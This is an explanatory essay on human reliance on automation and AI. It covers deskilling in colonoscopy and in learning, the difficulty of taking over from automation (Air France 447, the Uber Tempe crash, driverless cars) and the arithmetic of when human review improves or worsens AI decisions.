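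Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had nearly 28 years' experience on average and still did about half of their examinations without AI, so they were getting regular practice. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors would be unlikely to change much over a few months. They make this point to rule out other changes over time, but it applies just as well to deskilling.

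It is more plausible that the doctors didn't look as hard. Budzyń and colleagues similarly propose that people who get used to AI support become less motivated, focused and responsible without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they used AI to detect growths. A doctor who has stopped looking carefully might recover as soon as she realises it, while one who can no longer recognise an adenoma needs retraining. Researchers could find out which has happened by withdrawing the AI for good and measuring how quickly detection recovers.

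*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no decline in doctors' unaided detection at one Japanese centre. Researchers installed AI in half of the centre's endoscopy rooms and followed the results from 2021 to 2023. They analysed 4,712 patients, matched for similar characteristics across the two kinds of room. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the AI arrived got better at finding them without it, and the other doctors showed no significant change. In Poland, by contrast, the centres with the best initial results had the largest falls.

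This study was also observational, and it left out examinations by novices. But it lasted much longer than the Polish study, and doctors who were losing a skill should get worse over three years. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed research on AI and doctors' diagnoses published up to August 2026 and concluded that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting any harm is. The Polish result justifies running a proper trial, but it is too weak to show that AI makes doctors worse within three months.

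If the Polish result reflects an effect of AI, it also casts doubt on some evidence of AI's benefits. Many trials compare doctors' results with AI to the same doctors' results without it. In Poland, such a comparison would show a gain from 22.4% to 25.3%, although both figures are below the original 28.4%. A trial in US veterans' hospitals mostly avoids this problem by comparing hospitals that received AI devices with hospitals that did not. It covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that the devices significantly increased detection whatever the doctor's skill. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) notes that earlier studies of everyday practice had generally not found a benefit.

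### Learning with the answer at hand

The pilots and endoscopists had learned their jobs before they began using automation, but a student who uses AI from the start may get the right answers without learning how to find them.

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. During maths practice, some students used GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window, others used a version that, instead of answers, gave hints prepared with teachers, and the rest had no AI. All the students then took an exam without AI.

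Students with the ordinary chat window scored 48% higher in practice than students without AI, but 17% lower in the exam. Students whose AI tutor withheld answers scored 127% higher in practice than students without AI, and about the same in the exam. Withholding answers therefore prevented most of the harm, but neither group's better practice scores led to better exam scores.

A more accurate model might not have helped. GPT-4 made mistakes in these sessions, but a student who copies an answer skips the working whether or not the answer is right. With a perfectly accurate AI, she would have even less reason to try the problem herself.

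Adults at work may learn less too. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised trial at Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a basic task using a programming library new to them. Everyone could read instructions and search the web, and half could also use an AI assistant. Lenharo reports that on a quiz afterwards, the engineers with the assistant scored 50% on average and those without it scored 67%. The AI group did especially badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code.

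Shen and Tamkin also compared quiz scores by how people had used the assistant. Those who had it write all the code, or kept asking it to fix errors, averaged below 40%. People averaged 65% or more if they asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, asked for explanations along with the code, or had the assistant write code and then questioned it until they understood. ThePrint notes that the engineers who delegated fully worked faster but learned less.

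The engineers chose how to use the assistant, and each pattern of use included only a handful of people, so the results are weak evidence that programmers should ask for explanations. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able, and might have scored well anyway. The maths trial gives better evidence that the kind of help matters, because the researchers randomly assigned students to the two versions.

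A quiz given right after one task also can't show what a programmer will know after five years of using AI. She might learn what she missed when she has to fix the code, or she might ask the assistant to fix it. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist quoted by Lenharo, says people can now perform well by "borrowing skills from the AI" without developing those skills themselves.

In Claude Code usage data, Claude did more work per prompt for experts than for novices, partly because experts gave more precise directions. If beginners delegate the tasks that experts used to learn from, companies may eventually have fewer people who can direct the AI well. Companies might not notice for years, because their current experts would keep the work going.

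### How fast skills fade

People lose skills at different rates. The pilots in the 1971 study lost cognitive skills within four months. Boet and colleagues reported in a 2011 paper in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia*, which Casner and colleagues cite, that complex procedural skills lasted at least a year after a single session in a realistic simulator. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who lost access to an automated accounting system after using it for more than a decade. They found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Nobody had tested them while they were using the system, so nobody knows when they forgot.

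Aviation rules also set different time limits for different skills. Casner and colleagues explain that a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly alone by sight, but loses the right to fly on instruments, which demands more thought, after only six months. These limits reflect regulators' judgement of what is safe, not a sudden loss of ability at six months.

How well people retain a skill also depends on how well they first learned it. Hand-eye skills resist forgetting, and need only occasional practice, but only if people have practised them until they are automatic. Cognitive skills need more frequent practice however well people learned them. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring results about hand-flying may not apply to future pilots if airlines cut back on basic training.

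Practice also has to include the part of the job that the machine normally does. A pilot who switches off the autopilot but follows the flight director practises steering, while a computer still works out where to steer. Casner and colleagues think this probably isn't enough to maintain a pilot's instrument-reading skills. In their experiment, pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in refresher training handled the failures no better than the others, perhaps because the training repeats a few familiar faults.

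Nobody has established how much unaided practice endoscopists need to keep their skills. The Polish doctors worked without AI about half the time, which was too little if the AI caused the fall in detection. At the Japanese centre, where half the rooms had no AI, doctors' unaided performance did not decline. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, told Lenharo that there is no established solution to deskilling.

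### When a lost skill is no loss

People have let many skills lapse without regret. Robert Wachter, a doctor quoted by Rosenbluth, gives the example of examining a heart and lungs without a stethoscope, as doctors had to in the eighteenth century. Many doctors today would struggle to do it, and their patients are no worse off. Wachter asks whether losing skills to AI matters any more than this.

In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that young colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, newer techniques can deal with many of those complications without open surgery.

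The objection succeeds if the system never fails, is always available and needs no human to judge its work. Chehade's surgeons came closer to the first condition as their tools improved, but the improvement covered "many" complications, not all, and some patients may still need open surgery. It is much less serious for most people to lose a skill than for everyone to lose it, so a hospital could keep a few surgeons who are good at open surgery without requiring the skill of all of them.

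An airliner's instrument can give a false reading and the warning meant to detect it may not work, as in Casner and colleagues' simulator. A pilot who has lost the habit of comparing instruments may then follow the wrong one. This is why Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who wrote about the ironies of automation in 1983, worried about leaving people to handle only the situations that machines can't.

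The accountants ran into trouble because they lost access to their system, which can happen even if a system makes no errors. The same could happen to endoscopists whose AI stops working or who move to a hospital without it. Eric Poon of Duke Health says in Tanner's article that when the AI is missing, "everybody is uncomfortable".

A rough calculation shows how much availability can matter. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that AI really does lower doctors' unaided detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, and that it adds 8.1 points whenever it is on, as in the pooled trials:

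average detection rate = 22.4 + 8.1 × share of examinations with AI

If doctors have AI for every examination, they find adenomas in 30.5% of examinations, which is more than before AI was introduced. If they have it for half, they average about 26.5%, which is less than before. They match their earlier rate when they have AI for about 74% of examinations. On these assumptions, a hospital should use the AI for nearly every examination or not at all, since using it on alternate days would deskill doctors while providing only half of the benefit. The real figures may be quite different, but whenever a system weakens people's unaided performance, patchy access to it can leave them worse off than if they had never had it.

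Programmers mainly fail the condition about judging. Their AI tools may be available all day and write mostly good code, but someone still has to decide whether the code does what the company needs, and find out why when it doesn't. The engineers who learned with AI were particularly weak at diagnosing errors, which this work requires. If AI systems could also check code and diagnose its errors reliably, the argument for programmers keeping the skill would be much weaker.

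The poor exam results are less decisive than they look, because the students took the exam without a tool they might always have in later life. An adult who can't do long division by hand rarely suffers for it. But a student who hasn't understood the maths may not notice that she asked the AI the wrong question or that its answer can't be right. She also needs to understand some of that maths to learn the next topic.

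Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist who wrote an editorial published with the Polish study, tells Rosenbluth that AI differs from the stethoscope because it needs long-term human supervision. Developers train an algorithm on data from a particular time, and its performance can change as the world does. If doctors can no longer find adenomas themselves, they will have more trouble noticing when the AI starts to miss some. A hospital could still check the AI by keeping a small group of doctors in practice and having them regularly examine a sample of patients without it, or by comparing its results with cancers that turn up later. The second method needs less skill, but patients would have developed cancer before anyone noticed the fault.

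A perfect AI, meaning one that is accurate, aligned and verified, would make no errors for a doctor to catch. Nobody would need to supervise it if the verification stayed valid as patients and equipment changed. But these properties don't guarantee that it will be available. If a hospital's doctors had all lost the skill to examine patients without it, the hospital would have to stop examinations whenever the system was down, and would find it hard to refuse if the supplier doubled the price.

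## Can a person take over when the automation fails?

If a hospital's AI stops working, the hospital can postpone colonoscopies, but when an autopilot disconnects, someone has to fly the aircraft immediately. Designers of many automated systems rely on a person to take over in this way, even though that person may have done little but watch for hours.

### The tasks left over

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that people who supervise automation face the greatest demands when they are least prepared. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. Designers who think operators are unreliable try to replace them, but leave them the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate. Operators usually have to watch the automation and, when it goes wrong, either take over or call someone who can.

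When an operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, so she needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual. But she has had little practice, because the automation normally does the work. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. She may then not know whether the fault or her own corrections are causing the swings.

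She also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over because of an alarm doesn't have that time, so she has to act on very little information until she has checked the plant and thought about it.

Closer monitoring of the automation would help, but Bainbridge thought people could not keep it up for long. She cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Managers can make operators record the readings, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. The automation may also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it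 no longer can, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

Her remedies depend on how fast a failure develops and whether the process can safely stop. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If a dangerous failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if engineers can't make that response reliable, they should not build a plant whose failure would be unacceptable. An operator can handle the shutdown if the process can be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. When a failure develops at a speed between these two, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they need no thought.

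Bainbridge also suggested letting operators run the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators switching it to manual. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators need practice in solving problems as well as in following procedures. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators learn the least from ordinary work.

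Replacing the operator completely also removes the variability in how people respond. That variability makes people unreliable at routine work, but it lets them deal with events that no procedure covers. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which returns to Bainbridge's argument, calls this variability an "indispensable asset".

### Out of the loop

The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty of taking over after a period of automated control. A person who is out of the loop may be slow to notice a failure, slow to understand it, or clumsy in responding. Automation complacency makes slow noticing more likely, but someone who watches a system closely can still struggle to understand a failure or respond to it.

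An operator who chooses each action has to keep track of what the process is doing. If the automation chooses, she can follow along without working out what should happen next. Psychologists have found that people generally remember what they produce themselves better than what they only read. Similarly, a driver remembers the turns because she had to choose them, while a passenger who watched the same road may be unable to say how to get back.

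Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. It differs from general knowledge of a system. An engineer may understand how a valve works without knowing whether it is open.

### More automation and harder failures

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments in 2014 to test whether the problem gets worse with more automation. They expected more automation to improve results while it works and worsen them when it fails. They called this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

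Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated than another if it did more of the same function or also took on a later stage of the work, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. The researchers ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and by how people performed, treating results that did not differ significantly as ties. They then calculated a rank correlation, which is positive if an outcome tends to rise with automation and negative if it tends to fall, and averaged it across the experiments.

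| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |

The clearest result was the benefit of automation while it worked. The fall in workload narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the fall in situation awareness only just reached it. The correlations used ranks, so they show how consistently people did worse after a breakdown, but not how much worse.

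The trade-off looked much sharper in six experiments that compared systems for analysing information with systems that also helped to choose an action. The degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with performance while the automation worked and −0.90 with performance after it failed. This suggests that the danger increases well before full delegation. For example, a driver no longer has to work out a route once her app recommends one instead of just colouring the busy roads red, even if she is free to ignore the recommendation.

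However, only two of those six experiments measured how well people performed by hand after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weak evidence of exactly where the drop begins. The result still casts doubt on the common advice to choose a medium level of automation. The researchers found no level below which people got the benefits of automation without added risk.

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students doing simplified tasks. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues accept in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that this was a weakness, and that few experiments with real operators in realistic settings were available at the time.

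### A test in a nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same pattern among professionals. Licensed nuclear operating crews worked through realistic procedures in a full power plant simulator, by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. With more automation, the crews' situation awareness improved, their workload did not fall, and they handled failures no worse.

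Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not tested the lumberjack effect, because the automation never failed. A valve in the plant failed to close, while the automated system kept working and guided crews through a procedure. A system that helps people manage faults might well improve their response to a broken valve. To test the effect, the researchers would have had to make the guidance disappear or give wrong instructions.

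This objection seems right about the meta-analysis, whose figure for failures came from people who had to work by hand after the automation broke down. But operators also have to handle plant faults while the automation is working, so the result still matters for control room design. It suggests that more automation need not weaken a crew's response to every kind of emergency.

Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that only eight crews took part, perhaps too few to reveal a difference in how well they handled failures. The small sample can't explain the rise in situation awareness, which the experiment did detect, but Wickens and colleagues objected to how awareness was measured. Crews rated how important various plant readings were, and an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews' own ratings of how far out of the loop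 they felt did fit the lumberjack effect, and Wickens and colleagues thought the researchers had given those ratings too little weight.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticisms and kept their sceptical conclusion. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so designers can't reliably use experiments on simpler tasks to predict how people will perform in a control room. By the same reasoning, though, a result from a nuclear control room may reveal little about how people will perform in a cockpit or a car.

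In another experiment with nuclear procedures, Tao, a nuclear engineer, compared paper procedures, electronic ones and more automated computer-based ones. At the highest level of automation, operators performed well with a lower mental workload but had less situation awareness, which is the more familiar result. Differences between nuclear plants and other workplaces therefore can't fully explain the disagreement. How much the lumberjack effect matters to trained crews remains unsettled. The most helpful experiment would make the automation itself fail in a realistic control room.

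### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the next four and a half minutes in its final report of 2012. Times are in UTC.

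| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, and the automatic thrust control soon follows. One copilot takes the controls and raises the nose. |
| 2:10:16 | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds. The aircraft is climbing fast. |
| 2:10:50 | The second copilot is calling the captain. The stall warning starts and continues for 54 seconds. The copilot at the controls adds thrust but keeps raising the nose. |
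| About 2:11:10 | The aircraft reaches its highest point, near 38,000 feet, and starts to fall. |
| About 2:11:40 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and the stall warning soon stops. |
| From about 2:12 | The copilot briefly lowers the nose, and the stall warning starts again. |
| 2:14:28 | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea. Everyone on board dies. |

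An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The BEA found that the crew never identified the stall. The airspeed readings were wrong for about a minute at most, so the original fault had ended long before the crash.

The copilots had to take over without warning during a normal cruise. They should have set a known nose angle and engine power while they worked out which readings to believe. The BEA found that neither had trained in manual flying or the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude. So they may never have learned the skill they needed, rather than lost it by relying on the autopilot.

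The aircraft had also become harder to fly. An A330's flight computers normally prevent a pilot from stalling it, but without reliable speed data they switched to a mode that lacked this protection. The stall warning made matters worse, because it stopped when the measured speed was so low that the computers treated it as invalid. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning came back. He could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the problem. His position was much like that of Bainbridge's operator, who can't tell a fault from the effects of her own corrections.

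The captain had more experience, but he returned more than a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. He had not seen the climb, and the instrument readings were hard to reconcile. He had less than three minutes before the aircraft hit the water, whereas an operator at one of the plants Bainbridge described might have spent 15 minutes getting a feel for the process before adjusting it.

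The autopilot disconnected because it had lost the information it needed, not because it had set a wrong course. The same could happen even to an AI that never made a wrong decision.

### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on the crash in 2019.

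The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not detect that she was walking into the car's path.

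The software detected 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency response, so that false alarms would not cause violent braking. The operator was supposed to deal with real emergencies during that second, but the car did not alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

The NTSB concluded that the operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been watching the road. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 metres a second. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard would have stopped in about 60 metres, so the operator needed to notice Herzberg about three seconds before impact to stop in time.

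The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She spent about a third of the trip looking down and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road. This was a more serious lapse than losing focus after half an hour of careful watching, so the crash is poor evidence of how well a conscientious supervisor would have done.

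Uber's choices had made such a lapse more likely and more dangerous. Some months earlier, the company had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras facing the operator. Uber also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations for the investigation, those features avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the others.

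The NTSB found that Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency contributed to the crash. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing, and noted that Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars, left Volvo's automatic braking on and removed the one-second delay.

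### What accident reports leave out

Investigators write reports about flights that crash, but not about flights that landed safely because automation prevented a tired pilot's mistake. These two crashes therefore can't show whether automation makes travel more dangerous overall.

Suppose that pilots flying by hand would have 50 fatal crashes in a certain number of flights. Automation prevents 45 of these but causes five new ones in which the crew fails to take over. That leaves ten crashes, half involving a failed takeover. Someone who read all ten reports could reasonably say that automation played a part in half of all fatal crashes, even though it had also cut their number by 80%.

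Accident reports also leave out successful takeovers. The BEA examined more than a dozen earlier flights on which Airbus crews had lost their airspeed readings at cruising altitude. Those crews had been relying on autopilots too, but they kept control. Air France 447 is evidence that a sudden handover can end in disaster, but not that it usually does.

Accident reports are useful for showing how a system can fail, such as when a warning stops during a stall. To find out whether automation makes travel safer, researchers have to compare crash rates with and without it on similar journeys. Drivers tend to use automation on easy roads and switch it off when the driving gets difficult, so a low crash rate with the automation on may only reflect the easier roads.

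### Keeping the driver or removing her

Car companies have responded to the takeover problem in two ways. Some sell systems, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), that steer, brake and accelerate but require a driver to supervise and catch their mistakes. Others, such as Waymo, run taxis with nobody at the wheel, so the car has to handle its own mistakes or stop.

The supervising driver has the job that Bainbridge thought people could not do for long, though the evidence from driving is less clear-cut. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed. In some studies, drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on. Some studies found that automation changed drivers' mental workload for the worse, while others found it about the same as in manual driving.

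Regulators have found many crashes in which the driver had time to act. In 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation of Autopilot, an earlier Tesla system. The agency could judge when the hazard became visible in 109 crashes. In 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those 59, at least ten seconds before. The sample contains only crashes, so it doesn't show how often drivers took over successfully, but many of the failures to take over had little to do with a shortage of time.

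Other failures give the driver less chance to take over. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of Full Self-Driving in about 2.9 million Teslas. It had 58 reports of the cars breaking traffic laws, for example by driving through red lights or into the wrong lane, but had not found the system defective. One question was whether drivers had enough warning to intervene. If a car waits at a red light and then suddenly sets off, even an attentive driver may be in the junction before she can brake.

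Drivers' beliefs about a system also affect how closely they watch it. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's ruling that Tesla had used misleading marketing for its driver assistance, including the name "Autopilot".

The best-known peer-reviewed comparison of driverless cars with human drivers is by employees of Waymo, which runs the cars. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) compares Waymo's crashes up to January 2025 with those of human drivers in the areas where Waymo operated, excluding freeways. The human figures came mainly from police records.

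Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes per mile with a suspected serious injury or death (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). The interval is wide because there were few such crashes. The cars also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. The 56.7 million miles they drove were too few to establish whether they cause fewer deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly 1.3 per 100 million miles, which would mean less than one death over that distance.

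Waymo has an interest in a good result, but US regulators require it to report its crashes, so outsiders can check much of the data. The comparison group matters more, because it included drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. Waymo's advantage over a sober, attentive driver in a new car would presumably be smaller. But a city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis can sensibly compare them with the drivers on its roads, since the taxis would replace some of those drivers.

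The evidence for supervised systems is weaker. Tesla publishes its own crash figures, but they don't fully account for differences in roads, cars and drivers. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the affiliated Highway Loss Data Institute examined partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars in 2024 and found no convincing evidence that it prevented crashes. Those systems were much less capable than a driverless taxi, so the result doesn't show that a supervising driver would make a Waymo car less safe.

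Waymo also chooses where its cars operate, whereas private owners take supervised cars almost anywhere. It tested its cars with people behind the wheel before running them without drivers, so its record doesn't show that a company can skip the supervised stage. During that stage, the company needs supervisors who watch the road and checks on their attention, which Uber lacked.

Taking the driver out removes the problem of a sudden handover at speed, but it also removes a person who might have noticed something the software missed. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after some of its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. In 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A person at the wheel would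 probably have realised that she was under the car.

Driverless cars still sometimes depend on people. When a power cut disabled traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo taxis stopped in the road. Waymo said its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and that a surge of requests had caused delays. The staff had time to think because the cars had stopped, though this blocked traffic. This resembles Bainbridge's preference for systems that shut themselves down, which works for a taxi on a city street but would not have helped the crew of Air France 447.

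## Does human review improve a machine's decisions?

Waymo's remote staff give its taxis a second opinion in doubtful cases, such as whether it is safe to cross a junction. Many organisations go further and have someone review every decision a machine makes before it takes effect. A bank, for example, might ask a loan officer to sign off each loan decision a program makes. She can correct the program's mistakes, but she can also overrule it when it is right, so her review could make the bank's decisions worse.

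### How good a reviewer has to be

Suppose the machine is right with probability a. The reviewer corrects a share q of its errors and spoils a share r of its correct decisions. After her review:

accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)q

Review raises accuracy only if she corrects more decisions than she spoils:

(1 − a)q > ar

If the program gets 900 of 1,000 loan applications right and the officer corrects half of its 100 errors, she adds 50 right decisions, so she can wrongly reverse up to 50 of the 900, or about 5.6%, before she does more harm than good. If the program gets 990 right and she again corrects half of the errors, she fixes only five, so she can wrongly reverse up to five of the 990, or about 0.5%.

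The table follows an officer who always corrects half of the errors and spoils 2% of the correct decisions.

| Program's accuracy | Share she could spoil and still break even | Accuracy after her review |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6% | 93.2% |
| 95% | 2.6% | 95.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 97.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.05% | 98.0% |
| 100% | 0% | 98.0% |

The bank's reviewer improves its decisions until the program reaches about 96% accuracy. Above that, the bank would make better decisions without her, and no improvement in the program could raise the accuracy of the reviewed decisions above 98%. If the program were perfectly accurate, she would introduce an error every time she overruled it.

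She might overrule a better program less often, which would lower r. But she would have to know that it had improved, and she would probably catch a smaller share of its errors too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare faults. It also cites Bastani and Cachon, who showed that an employer has to pay supervisors more to keep them vigilant as an AI becomes more accurate.

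The formula gives all errors the same weight, but some often do more harm than others. Someone reviewing the results of a program that reads scans might catch a missed cancer but also send some healthy patients for a second scan. If each error she corrects would have done 20 times as much harm as each error she introduces, she can reverse about 10% of the correct decisions of a 99%-accurate program before her review does more harm than good.

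### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The table gives the average difference in standard deviations (g), which is positive where the combination did better.

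| The combination compared with | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better one, where that was people | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better one, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better one, in choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
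| The better one, in creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

Help from an AI usually improved people's work. But when the AI was already better than people, adding a person usually made the results worse, and this is when a company would be most tempted to automate.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from the same research team, which used the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%. Together they were right 69% of the time, so for every 100 reviews people must have rejected at least four of the AI's correct answers. In the second, people classified pictures of birds. People alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%, so people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors the AI made. Vaccaro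 and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

The bird result also shows that a machine can be worth using even if it is less accurate than the people who review it, as long as it makes different mistakes than they do.

The better of the two alone is a high standard for people and AI working together, because a bank may not know in advance whether its officers or its program will do better. The experiments also covered only the tasks that researchers chose to study, and about 85% of those tasks involved choosing from a fixed set of options. The gain when creating content, such as text or images, was not statistically significant by itself, but it differed significantly from the loss when choosing between options. In the bargaining experiment by Zhu and colleagues, players who edited the AI's proposals often made good trades smaller.

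### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the X-ray. At other times they also saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

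The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists did move their answers towards the estimates, and their diagnoses improved when the AI was confident and got worse when it was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their diagnoses.

Agarwal and colleagues found that two mistakes explain this pattern best. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its estimate as independent of their own judgement although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose that half of the patients with certain symptoms have a disease, and that a faint shadow on the X-ray raises the chance to 60%. If a radiologist and the AI both base their estimates on that shadow alone, their agreement leaves the chance at 60%. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as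 independent evidence will put the chance at about 69%.

According to the researchers' model, radiologists whose only mistake was giving the AI too little weight would still benefit from seeing its estimates. Double counting, however, can leave radiologists worse off than if they had not seen the estimates.

From these results, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a hospital should give most cases either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, and only a few to a radiologist who can see the AI's estimate. If radiologists correctly combined that estimate with their own assessment, many more cases should go to radiologists with AI, so better training might change this division. A hospital could also give the AI the clinical history, which would remove one of radiologists' clearest advantages, but privacy rules and practical obstacles make this difficult at present.

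### Do newer models change the picture?

The radiology experiment used an image classifier described in 2019, and the 2024 meta-analysis covered few of the language models that people now use. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their comparison for generative AI only, using almost entirely different experiments. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 results in 420 papers). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

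The loss is larger than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, so this is not good evidence that the problem is getting worse. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They warn that errors may remain. Because they included only peer-reviewed work, many of the experiments probably used models well behind the current ones.

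Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but only three experiments in the 2024 data had assigned the parts in advance, too few to show a significant gain. People also improved more over working alone when the AI explained its answers. The explanations may simply have made people follow the AI more, which would raise their average score if the AI was usually right, even if the explanations didn't help them find errors.

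An organisation can also have people review only the cases in which the AI is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this with 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model answered 46 of them (38%) correctly. A reviewer who corrected half of the 76 wrong answers could spoil more than 80% of the right ones without lowering overall accuracy. Selective review is therefore promising even for people who would lower accuracy if they reviewed everything, though it can't catch errors that the model makes confidently.

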